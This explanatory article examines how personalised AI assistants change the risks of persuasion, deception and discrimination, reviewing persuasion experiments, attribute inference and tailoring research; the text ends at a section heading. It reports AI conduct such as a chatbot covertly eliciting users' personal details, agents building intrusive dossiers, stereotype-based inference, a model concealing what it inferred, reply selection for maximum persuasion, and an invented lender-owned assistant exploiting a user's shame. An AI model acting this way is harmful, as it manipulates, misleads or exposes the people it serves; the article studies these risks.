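# How personalised AI changes the risks of persuasion, deception and discrimination

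## What is a personalised assistant, and how can its risks be measured?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs that run on large language models, which learn from vast quantities of text to produce new text. Personalisation means changing an AI system's output according to information that the system holds or infers about the individual user. This information makes up the user's profile. Without personalisation, a language model gives much the same answer to two people who type the same question. If a user has mentioned cooking for a child with a nut allergy, a personalised assistant can leave pesto out of next week's meal plan without a reminder.

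The same information could also make an assistant better at changing its user's mind, more likely to leave them with a false belief, or prone to giving some groups of people worse answers than others. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Tailored to you* that earlier research on recommender systems and targeted advertising found that personalised systems can shape people's preferences as well as adapt to them. It is hard to establish whether AI assistants do the same, because language models persuade, mislead and discriminate to some degree even without a profile of the user. Studies therefore need to measure how much the profile adds to these effects.

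### Where a profile comes from

The simplest way to get personal information is to ask the user for it. In ChatGPT's custom instructions, people write what the assistant should take into account and how it should reply. Researchers tend to use forms. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, participants spent a median of 26 minutes on a survey about their personality, habits, hobbies and life events before they talked to an assistant.

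A memory feature stores facts or summaries from past conversations and supplies them to the model in later ones. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes an older version, which keeps an explicit list of items, and a newer one, which continually updates a broader summary. Claude saves short entries under separate topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

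An assistant can also guess things a user hasn't told it. Google (2026) gives the example of a user with hundreds of photos from a golf course. Gemini might conclude that this person loves golf, when they actually dislike it and go there for their son's sake. When an assistant guesses only from what a user writes or how they write it, the result is implicit personalisation.

The remaining source is data from outside the user's chats with the assistant. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) describes a user who wants ideas for a family weekend. Meta AI combines what it has stored from earlier chats with the home location on the user's Facebook profile and the country-music videos they recently watched, neither of which the user told the assistant about.

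In practice, assistants combine these sources, and users can see only part of the information that shapes a reply. OpenAI says that the memory summary it shows users may omit details, and that the list of sources under a reply may not include every factor that shaped it. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that the system made from it.

By late 2026 the large consumer assistants all had some version of this:

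- ChatGPT can use past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.
- Claude has memory on by default for individual users, though Anthropic leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics unless the user opts in.
- Gemini has an optional feature called Personal Intelligence, which Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, announced for Google in January as a US beta. It connects Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to the assistant. In November Gemini gained a summary of what it has kept from a user's conversations, as Davies (2026) reported in *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary*.
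- Meta AI stores certain details from one-to-one chats and draws on Facebook and Instagram data.
- Apple announced its own more personal assistant in June, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Apple debuts Siri AI as a more personal assistant built on Gemini*.

### How a profile reaches the answer

The simplest way to personalise an assistant is to put text about the user in its system prompt. These are instructions that the operator gives the assistant before a conversation starts, and the user normally does not see them. For one group of participants, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model turn each person's survey answers into a short description in plain words. For example, a score of 4 out of 5 on one scale became "often stays on task". They put this description into the system prompt, along with guidance on how to tailor replies. For another group, they used a summary of the participant's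 earlier sessions, which they regenerated at the end of each day. The model itself is the same for every user, but it computes its answer from all the text it is given, so different text about the user produces a different answer.

Years of chat history either won't fit into a prompt or would crowd out the rest of it. Retrieval searches the user's stored data for passages relevant to the current request and adds only those to the prompt. Claude searches past chats this way. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT searches a user's history only when the context is likely to improve the response. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the search step is the weak point, because if the search misses a user's allergy, the assistant responds as if the allergy were not in the profile.

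Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by training it further on a user's feedback or past interactions. Giving each user a full copy of a large model would be far too expensive. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) describes a cheaper method, in which developers freeze the main model and train a small add-on module for each person, with less than 1% as many parameters as the main model. Developers can also fine-tune one shared model on many users' conversations paired with their profiles, so that it learns how to use profiles in general.

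A reward model scores candidate answers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained one on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In the personalised version, the reward model also received the participant's age, gender, party, initial opinion and other details, so the chosen reply could differ from person to person. A developer could instead train the reward model to score replies for accuracy or sales, and the personal details would then serve that goal.

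### One loan question, three profiles

Suppose three people each ask an assistant whether to borrow £6,000 to replace a car. (The cases are invented.)

Marta has told the assistant that she is self-employed and that her income varies from month to month. The assistant suggests a loan with flexible repayments and works out what she would owe in her worst month of last year. The profile has made the answer more useful, and Marta can check every step.

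A lender owns Daniel's assistant and has trained it to increase loan applications. Its memory holds several late-night conversations about his divorce and his fear of failing his children. It tells him that a good father would not leave his kids waiting at a bus stop, and that he should apply tonight. This reply is manipulative, even if everything in it is true, because it exploits Daniel's shame and gives him no reason to think the loan is a good one.

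The assistant refers Amina to an expensive short-term lender, although it referred a neighbour with the same income, debts and credit record to two high-street banks. Amina's name suggests that she belongs to an ethnic minority. This is discrimination, which means worse treatment or outcomes for people because of a group they belong to. It can happen directly or through a proxy, a seemingly neutral feature such as a name, dialect or postcode that reveals group membership. Daniel might notice the pressure, but Amina has little chance of noticing anything because she never sees the answer her neighbour got.

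The same system prompt and retrieval step could produce all three answers, so the definitions have to distinguish the good case from the bad ones by something other than the technology.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define persuasion as influence on beliefs or actions that a person can, at least in theory, resist. Coercion, by contrast, relies on threats or other irresistible incentives. Persuasion includes both rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Many philosophers count influence as manipulation only if it is intentional and covert. El-Sayed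 and colleagues instead define manipulative outputs by their likely effect, so they do not have to settle whether a language model has intentions.

Deception here means manipulating someone by causing them to hold a false belief, through false statements, omission or concealment, in a way that serves the deceiver's aim or the system's training goal. The definition includes the training goal because a model can learn to mislead people without anyone having planned it, for instance if users reward it for telling them what they want to hear. Daniel's assistant manipulates him without deceiving him. If it also hid the commission that the lender earns, and Daniel believed its advice was impartial, it would be deceiving him too.

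In practice, rational persuasion and manipulation can be mixed together. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Good reasons can also lead to harm. For example, a parent might follow excellent advice on nutrition and serve a child a meal with an ingredient the child is allergic to.

Definitions of persuasion differ. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reserves the term for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. Experiments usually measure how far opinions moved, regardless of the cause, so their results may include effects that Simon wouldn't call persuasion. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues ran, for example, 19% of the models' checkable claims were rated inaccurate, and any opinion change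 those claims caused still counts towards the persuasive effect.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 adults in the UK. They randomly assigned participants either to talk with a language model instructed to argue for a political position or to a control group that had no such conversation. Everyone rated how much they agreed with statements of that position on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the average rating in the conversation group minus the average in the control group.

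Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Comparing against the control group accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as people answering differently the second time they see a question.

The average effect was 9.4 percentage points. For example, if the control group ended at 50, the conversation group would end at 59.4. Simon compares a shift of about ten points to going from mildly opposed to beer to lukewarm about it, while still preferring wine. Percentage points are easy to confuse with percentages. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, a gain of 2.26 points and a relative increase of 27%.

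Studies with other scales often report a standardised effect size, most commonly Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). If the standard deviation is 25, a ten-point difference on the opinion scale gives a *d* of 0.4. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The size of *d* also depends on which standard deviation is used. For their daily measures, Akbulut and colleagues used the spread that remained after their statistical model had allowed for stable differences between participants. That spread is narrower than the ordinary standard deviation, so the same raw difference gives a larger *d*.

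Odds are the third common format, and the most misleading at first sight. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions online against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The odds that participants would end up in closer agreement with their opponent were 81.2% higher with a GPT-4 that had their profile than with a human who did not. That does not mean 81.2% more people changed their minds. If 30 in 100 people end above some level of agreement, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives 0.78, or about 44 people in 100.

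### What tailoring adds

The 81.2% figure compares AI opponents that had a profile of the participant with human opponents that didn't, so it doesn't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the profile. Salvi and colleagues tested all four combinations of AI or human opponent, with or without a profile. The profile consisted of gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The table shows the odds of greater agreement relative to a human opponent without a profile.

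| Opponent | Without profile | With profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | baseline | −15.7% |
| GPT-4 | +21.9% | +81.2% |

Replacing the human with GPT-4 multiplies the odds by 1.219. Giving GPT-4 the profile multiplies them again by 1.487, for a combined increase of 1.812 times. Only the 1.487 measures the effect of tailoring, and it is far less certain than the combined figure. The original article called this effect statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04. (The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large if tailoring made no difference; researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.) In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% fall in the odds to a 127.6% rise. The experiment had 150 debates for each type of opponent,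 too few to establish whether tailoring had no effect or more than doubled the odds.

Studies should therefore measure the added effect of tailoring, which is the persuasive effect of a tailored message minus that of a generic message from the same persuader. If *T*, *G* and *C* are the average final opinions in the tailored, generic and control groups, the added effect is (*T* − *C*) − (*G* − *C*), or *T* − *G*. An assistant can have a large persuasive effect and an added effect near zero. Hackenburg and colleagues found something close to this. Pooling three of the technical routes (profile in the prompt, fine-tuning and a personalised reward model), they estimated an added effect of 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Their sample was large enough to distinguish such a small effect from zero.

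Even a comparison within one persuader needs care. In a conversation, the "generic" chatbot can still adapt to what the participant types, so *T* − *G* measures the effect of the extra profile but not of what the model learns during the conversation. The two versions may also differ in more than the profile. Akbulut and colleagues found that, after the first of five daily sessions, participants were less inclined to take advice from an assistant with memory than from one without (*d* = −0.35). The memory was still empty that day, but the assistants also differed in their guidance on how to personalise, which the researchers suggest may explain the gap.

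The other risks need the same kind of comparison. To find out whether a profile makes an assistant more misleading, researchers have to compare its error rate with and without the profile. For discrimination, they use a counterfactual test, in which they send the same request twice, change only the user's apparent identity, and compare the answers. In Amina's case, this would mean sending her request again under her neighbour's name.

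## What can an assistant work out about its user?

Amina, in the loan example, never told the assistant her ethnicity, but her name suggested it. Most messages contain similar clues, because where people live, how old they are and what they do all day affect what they ask and how they word it. Language models learn these associations as a by-product of learning to predict text. For example, "y'all" is more common in writing from the American South, so a model that infers where a writer is probably from can better predict their next words.

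### Clues in an ordinary message

A user might ask an assistant, "Can you suggest a veggie traybake for Sunday? My eldest is back from uni, so make it filling. I can pop to Tesco after my shift, but the buses are useless after eight." A careful reader could draw several conclusions about the user, some much safer than others.

| Clue | Possible conclusion | How safe is it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Tesco", "uni", "traybake" | Lives in Britain | Very likely |
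| "My eldest is back from uni" | Has at least two children and is between 40 and 60 | The children are nearly certain. The age is rougher, since someone who had a child at 18 could be 36. |
| "After my shift" | Works in a hospital, shop or warehouse | Shift work is likely, but the type of job is a guess. |
| "The buses are useless" | Doesn't drive | Uncertain. The car may be at the garage. |
| "Veggie" | Is vegetarian | Uncertain. The dish may be for a guest. |
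| Cooking for the family | Is a woman | Very weak. Plenty of fathers cook. |

An assistant can infer more from several clues together than from each one separately. A user who says "uni" could be in Britain or Australia, and one who shops at Tesco could be in Britain, Ireland or a few countries in central Europe, but a user who does both is probably in Britain. With a memory feature, an assistant can also combine clues from months of conversations. If the same user later asks how to contest a speeding ticket, they probably drive, even if earlier clues suggested otherwise.

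### How accurate are the guesses?

In an early example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 worked out from a comment that its writer lived in Melbourne. The comment mentioned getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that drivers make there.

For their main experiment, the researchers took 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labelled eight attributes by hand, such as age, location and income. They then had nine language models guess the same attributes from the comments. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses did 95.2% of the time. It did well on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%). It did worst on income (62.5%), for which there were only 40 labels.

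These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, who could also be wrong. The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and kept only labels they were at least "quite certain" about. GPT-4 would presumably do worse on a random person who had written little about themselves. The bigger change is that the models were about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than the human readers.

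Removing obvious personal details gave only partial protection. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes the names, places, dates, ages and similar items it detects. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. The edited comments still contained local slang and other context.

An assistant can also ask questions. The same researchers simulated a friendly chatbot with hidden instructions to find out the user's location, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal these details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. The researchers didn't test this on real people, for ethical reasons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since studied inference with a game in which one player hides a personal detail and the other tries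 to guess it. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists inference among the abilities that its studies have demonstrated in AI models. Those studies involved over 80,000 participants across many kinds of experiment.

Newer systems can also look up information online. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) tested whether models given only an account name or link could choose the owner's attributes from a list, including whether they were liberal or conservative. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026), Paleka, Lermen and colleagues built an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own, to write dossiers on consenting volunteers from sources that anyone can query online. On intrusive questions about family, relationships and location, agents matched professional investigators at an eighteenth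 of the cost. The volunteers rated their own dossiers as highly accurate, and their median estimate of the human work each represented was 30 hours.

Some of the findings came from combining facts that were harmless on their own. In one case the agent worked out a home address from the family's email domain, which encoded the street and house number. In another it compared two relationship timelines and exposed an affair that the volunteer had thought was well hidden. An assistant with web access and its user's full name has much of what it would need to run this kind of investigation, though ordinary assistants don't do so.

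Politics and personality are harder to check. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), participants rated how accurately a model had described their political views and personality after talking with them. The questionnaire included two sample answers about politics. One described the user as pragmatic and focused on evidence, and the other gave no guess because the user had not mentioned any political topic. Most people would accept the first description, so a high rating for it wouldn't show that the model had learned anything about them.

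When users express opinions, assistants generalise from them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) simulated users who revealed a political identity over seven messages, then later asked the assistant to place the user on a scale from 0 to 10. It concluded that the assistants treated the users' statements as signs of a broader political identity as well as positions on the question at hand. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested personas that never stated their politics. ChatGPT's answers still followed patterns typical of Republican or Democratic voters, although some of the variation was random. Simulated personas are probably easier to read than real people, whose opinions are less consistent.

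### What happens inside the model

A model's answers could differ between users simply because their words differ. Some researchers have looked instead for an internal representation of the user that the model builds and relies on. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train the probe by adjusting the weights so that a high total indicates, for example, an older user.

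Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to identify a user's attributes from the internal activations of a version of Meta's Llama 2. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user played a given role, such as a teenager or a wealthy person. After each conversation they added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or another attribute) and read the activations at the end. Their best probes identified age, gender, education and social class with 94% to 98% accuracy on conversations not used in training.

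Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a simple classifier reached 92% to 98% accuracy using only the wording of the conversations, with no data from inside the model. The role-played users had revealed the attribute in what they said, so a probe could score highly by detecting the same words. Chen and colleagues had argued against this explanation because probe accuracy generally rose in deeper layers. Garg concludes that the probes' scores neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

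Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues added *Nv* to an activation, where *v* is a direction associated with an attribute and *N* sets how far to push. They asked 30 questions per attribute and generated a pair of answers to each, for instance one with the activations pushed towards "male" and one towards "female". GPT-4 then matched the answers to the settings correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute.

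Some of the changes were harmful. When the researchers asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first offered both direct and connecting flights. After they shifted the activations towards low social class, it claimed there were no direct flights.

The experiment shows that these directions can control the model's answers. But the researchers chose how strongly to apply them, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary conversation has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues also built the dashboard named in their paper's title, which displays the probes' readings during a chat and lets users correct them. In a small study of 19 people, most of them students or researchers, participants appreciated seeing the readings, which helped them notice biased behaviour.

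### Where inference fails

Even a sensible clue can lead to the wrong conclusion if the trait is rare. Suppose 2% of an assistant's users are nurses, and that 60% of nurses mention their shifts, compared with 10% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 users, 120 nurses and 980 other people would mention a shift, so only about 11% of the users who mention one would be nurses. That is more than five times the share among all users, but guessing "nurse" would still be wrong almost nine times out of ten. The share of people who have a trait is called the base rate, and ignoring it makes a guess look far more reliable than it is.

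Stereotypes cause a different problem, because the association may be exaggerated or false. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models. The user began each conversation with an introduction that either stated a fact about themselves, such as being 16, or gave no personal information. The user then asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some stereotypically linked to a group.

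When the user had given no personal information, all three models inferred it from stereotypes, particularly for gender and race. Sometimes the stereotype outweighed what the user had said. For example, a man introduced himself as male and then talked about clothing design and similar hobbies, and Google's Gemma 2 treated him as a woman. The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions, so a probe couldn't have learned to connect clothing design with women, and any such connection had to come from the language model. This makes the result less vulnerable to Garg's objection.

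An association that holds for a group can also be wrong about people who differ from that group. If 70% of people who like clothing design were women, a model that always guessed "woman" for them would be 70% accurate overall but wrong about every man with that hobby. Such mistakes can make a tailored message less persuasive. Even a correct guess about a user's identity can lead the assistant to give worse answers.

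Users can't reliably find these mistakes by asking the assistant. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that some models retained a user's stated group internally but declined to name it when asked directly. Steering the model's activations towards the stated identity countered the stereotypes effectively, but that requires access to the model's internals.

A simpler precaution is to tell the model what counts as evidence. *GraphProfiler* (2026), a system for inferring sensitive attributes from a person's writing, instructs its model not to guess from stereotypes. The model may use indirect clues only if they are concrete and about the user, and it must answer "Unknown" if the text doesn't support a conclusion. Under these rules, a model could infer from the recipe request that the writer lives in Britain and has children, but it would have to answer "Unknown" for the writer's gender.

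### Predicting which arguments will work

An assistant can know a user's age or home town without knowing what would change their mind. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research, notes that an argument's effect depends on who the user is and what they already thought. If a model could predict that effect from a person's history, it could choose its arguments accordingly.

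Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. Their system predicts whether a reply earned a delta. It first writes a search query about the poster, such as whether they value individual autonomy over collective benefit in healthcare, then retrieves relevant entries from their earlier Reddit activity and summarises them in a profile. The researchers trained both the query writer and the summariser to produce whatever improved the predictions.

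They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted deltas that were real with the share of real deltas that the model predicted. A perfect score is 1. For Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, F1 rose from 0.33 without a profile to 0.47 with one. The gain was smaller on another measure, the chance that the model ranks a random successful reply above a random unsuccessful one. That chance rose from 65% to 68%, where guessing would get 50%. For GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, it fell from 64% to 63%.

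Profiles of demographic traits were a poor substitute for these trained profiles. With GPT-4o mini, they cut F1 from 0.25 to below 0.08. With the large Llama model, they did better than no profile but worse than the trained profiles.

No single trait always helped, either. With a smaller Llama model, details of how a person reasons were associated with better predictions on political posts that made a value judgement, but with worse predictions on similar posts about social and moral questions. The most useful parts of a person's history also differed between models, and any two models shared only about a quarter of their top five entries. If the histories contained clear signs of what persuades each person, the models would probably have overlapped more. People who post on ChangeMyView have also invited others to argue with them, so the predictions may not carry over to people who haven't,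 such as someone asking an assistant for a recipe.

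## Why might a tailored message persuade better than a good general one?

Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) traces the technique of fitting an argument to its audience back to Aristotle. Psychologists, health campaigners and advertisers tested it in hundreds of experiments before language models could write the messages. Tailored messages usually did better on average, but how much better depended heavily on what the researchers compared them with.

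### How tailoring could help

Suppose a smoker called Tom has a young daughter, has tried to quit twice and worries about gaining weight. A health service could send him its standard leaflet or write him a letter. The letter could mention his daughter to show that it is meant for him, point out that his second attempt lasted three weeks longer than his first, and explain how to quit without gaining weight, which the leaflet might leave out. Hawkins, Kreuter and colleagues (2008), in *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health*, call these three techniques personalisation (in a narrower sense than usual), feedback and content matching.

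Mentioning Tom's daughter helps mainly by making the letter feel relevant. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion, people think harder about a message that concerns them. *Weight Management in Young Adults*, a review of online health programmes, notes that people pay more attention to tailored messages, process them more deeply and like them more. A message can feel relevant even if its content is the same for everyone, for example if it tells readers that the information is "especially designed for you" (*Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies*). But closer attention helps only if the argument is good, because a careful reader is also more likely to notice a bad one.

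The advice about weight addresses the belief that is keeping Tom from quitting. If he already accepts that smoking is dangerous, more evidence about lung cancer probably won't do much to persuade him.

People also do the same thing for different reasons. Someone who volunteers in order to meet people responds better to a message about networking, while someone with altruistic goals responds better to one about the benefits to society. In *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) call fitting a message to a person's motives motivational matching. It includes matching messages to personality and to moral or political values.

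A meta-analysis pooled 702 experiments, with 206,482 participants, on messages matched to people's motives. Matched messages had an average advantage of *r* = 0.20, a correlation equivalent to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.4. The advantage was 0.30 over messages that conflicted with the person's motives but only 0.17 over generic ones, so part of the benefit in the first comparison comes from the conflicting messages doing badly. Results varied so widely that, for most outcomes, the predicted range for a new experiment ran from −0.20 or lower to above 0.50. Matching could therefore easily fail or backfire in a particular case.

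In a framework that Kellogg Insight describes, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that tailoring a message to someone's values and preferences should work better than tailoring it to demographic details, which may be too broad to be very useful. For example, an advertiser might show a science-fiction fan a trailer for a fantasy film without knowing that this person can't stand dragons and elves.

Earlier reviews seem to support this. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues report that tailoring to demographics or health beliefs typically gave an *r* of 0.06 to 0.10. *Does tailoring matter?* (2007), which covers 57 studies of printed health messages with 58,454 people, found an *r* of 0.074. But those studies were attempts to change health behaviour, which is hard, whereas 64% of the motivational matching experiments used students. When researchers tested motivational matching on patients or people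 at risk of illness, the average advantage also fell below 0.10.

Some matching doesn't need a personal profile. Chocolate sells better when the message is about taste, and yoghurt when it is about nutrition, whoever is reading. In the same meta-analysis, fitting a message to the product or situation had a larger advantage (0.22) than fitting it to the person (0.17).

### How tailoring could backfire

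Tom might resent a letter that mentions his daughter. Psychologists use the term reactance for the resistance people feel when they think someone is trying to steer them. Personal details can also feel intrusive.

The evidence for these effects is weaker than one might expect. *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) combined 53 experiments and found that personalised ads improved attitudes and intentions more than generic ones did. The experiments had more than 11,000 participants, according to MediaCat's *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*. Perceived relevance explained the advantage, while perceived intrusiveness had no significant effect. This doesn't prove that relevance caused the advantage, since people may call an ad relevant because they like it. The study also measured intentions, which often differ from what people do.

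Knowing about the targeting doesn't seem to make people find tailored ads less persuasive either. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people political ads matched to their personality, some with a pop-up warning. Across three studies with 1,767 participants in total, people judged the matched ads more persuasive, and the warning made no meaningful difference. But people's judgements of an ad are only a rough guide to whether it would change their minds.

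A more predictable problem is that the message may not fit the person who receives it. If the health service wrongly concludes that Tom worries about money, it will send him a letter about the price of cigarettes and leave out the advice he needs. Whether tailoring is worthwhile depends on how often such mistakes happen and how serious they are.

### When tailoring beats the best generic message

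If a persuader knew exactly how each message would affect each person, the gain from tailoring would be:

*gain = (average over people of the effect of each person's best message) − (average effect of the single best message)*

The gain from tailoring is large only if people differ in which message works best on them. It isn't enough that some people change their minds more easily than others. If message A works best on everyone, a persuader should send everyone A, even if it moves some people by ten points and others by one.

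Suppose that there are two groups of equal size and two messages, which move opinions by the following number of points:

| | Message A | Message B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 4 |

The best generic message is A, with an average effect of 5. Perfect tailoring sends A to group 1 and B to group 2, for an average of 5.5. The gain is only half a point, although the groups prefer different messages.

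Suppose the persuader identifies each person's group correctly with probability *p*. Group 1 moves by 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 3*p*, on average. Group 2 moves by 5*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + *p*. The average over both groups is 3.5 + 2*p*, which is higher than 5 only if *p* is above 0.75. A persuader who guesses at random gets 4.5 and would do better by sending everyone A. The persuader could also send B only to people who are more than 75% likely to be in group 2, and A to everyone else. If those probabilities are accurate, this does at least as well on average as sending everyone A.

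In this example, choosing A over B as the generic message adds a full point, twice as much as perfect tailoring. Campaigns may often get this choice wrong. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that campaigners are bad at judging how an ad will affect people unlike themselves.

### Matching ads to personality

The best-known field test is by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. They used Facebook Likes to find groups of people with similar personalities. For example, liking the science-fiction series *Stargate* was associated with introversion, and liking the page "Making People Laugh" with extraversion. They then reached 3.1 million women with ads for a British beauty retailer, some designed for introverts and some for extraverts. Women who saw an ad that matched their personality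 were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as those who saw a mismatched one.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because it compares tailored ads with deliberately mismatched ones. We can also use the published counts to compare tailored ads with the best generic ad. The table shows purchases per 100,000 women reached.

| Audience | Ad for introverts | Ad for extraverts |
| --- | --- | --- |
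| Introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| Average | 13.6 | 11.3 |

Showing everyone the ad for introverts would have led to 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women, compared with 15.1 for matched ads, so matching increased purchases by 11% rather than 54%. Even this smaller gain depends on extraverts having made 117 purchases after the matched ad and 90 after the ad for introverts, a difference that could be due to chance.

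A second experiment advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness, a trait that reflects how much someone prefers novelty to convention. People who saw an ad matched to their openness were 1.31 times as likely to install the app as people who saw a mismatched one. But highly open people installed it slightly more often after seeing the ad meant for people low in openness (0.54% against 0.48%, a difference that could be due to chance). That ad therefore did at least as well as the other with both groups, so the company would have lost nothing by showing it to everyone.

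The third experiment did compare a tailored ad with a company's usual one. The standard ad for a puzzle game promised "intense action". For an audience that appeared to be introverted, the researchers replaced it with "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" Installs rose from 0.32% to 0.37% of the people reached. The new ad could have been better for everybody, although the researchers' further analysis suggested that this wasn't the whole explanation.

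Another weakness of all three experiments is that Facebook's advertising system chooses which members of an audience see an ad, and favours people it predicts will respond. The people who saw different ads may therefore have differed in ways unrelated to whether the ad matched them.

Later evidence is less favourable. *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies and found that digital traces such as Likes predict only about 5% of the variance in personality. Messages tailored to personality had negligible effects on behaviour. Once the researchers accounted for flaws in the studies, the combined effect of predicting personality and tailoring to it was close to zero.

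The weak predictions alone could explain much of this. If a trait follows a bell curve, a prediction that explains 5% of its variance puts people on the correct side of the average only about 57% of the time. In the example with messages A and B, the persuader needed to be right 75% of the time.

The results on motivational matching look better partly because the researchers often knew people's motives. The average advantage was 0.22 when they induced a motive, for example with a short task before the message. It was 0.17 when they measured the motive and 0.14 when they inferred it from something else, such as nationality, though the difference between 0.17 and 0.14 could be due to chance. An AI assistant would often have to infer motives too. It might do so more accurately than an advertiser who knows only a single Like, since it may have months of the user's messages.

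### Cambridge Analytica and political microtargeting

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that supported Donald Trump, obtained data on 87 million Facebook users (Andrews, 2018). Its use of this data around the 2016 US election made microtargeting famous. Michal Kosinski, one of the researchers behind the Facebook experiments, told Andrews that psychological targeting works. But those experiments tested ads for cosmetics and games, and nobody has established whether Cambridge Analytica's ads changed any votes. Matz and colleagues mention news reports that a 2016 campaign used psychological profiles to discourage people from voting, but they say it is uncertain whether those reports are true.

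Research on other campaigns makes a large effect unlikely. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) concluded that even large digital advertising campaigns in presidential elections probably have only modest effects on who votes. A large study of presidential campaign ads by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), which Harukawa (2021) summarises, found that the ads' effects were small on average and varied little between people. If everyone responds to an ad in much the same way, a campaign gains little by choosing who sees it.

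Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) found a larger advantage from targeting when they tested it against the best generic ad. According to MIT News (*Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*), they first randomly assigned over 23,000 people to watch one of many video ads about a US immigration bill or a universal basic income, or to a control group that saw only basic information. A machine-learning model used the results to learn which ads worked on whom. The researchers then assigned over 5,000 new people to see the ad that had done best overall, a random ad, an ad the model chose for them, or only the basic information.

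Targeting ads by a single attribute, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. If that ad raised support for a policy by 3 points, targeted ads would raise it by up to about 5. Adding more attributes, such as age and moral values, brought no further benefit. Most of the gain from targeting therefore came from a fact that many real campaigns already know about voters, and required no psychological profile.

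The benefit also differed substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common type of campaign. Real campaigns would struggle to collect the data. David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that an online advertiser can see whether someone bought the product and use this to improve its targeting, but a political campaign rarely learns whether an ad changed someone's mind.

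### What language models change

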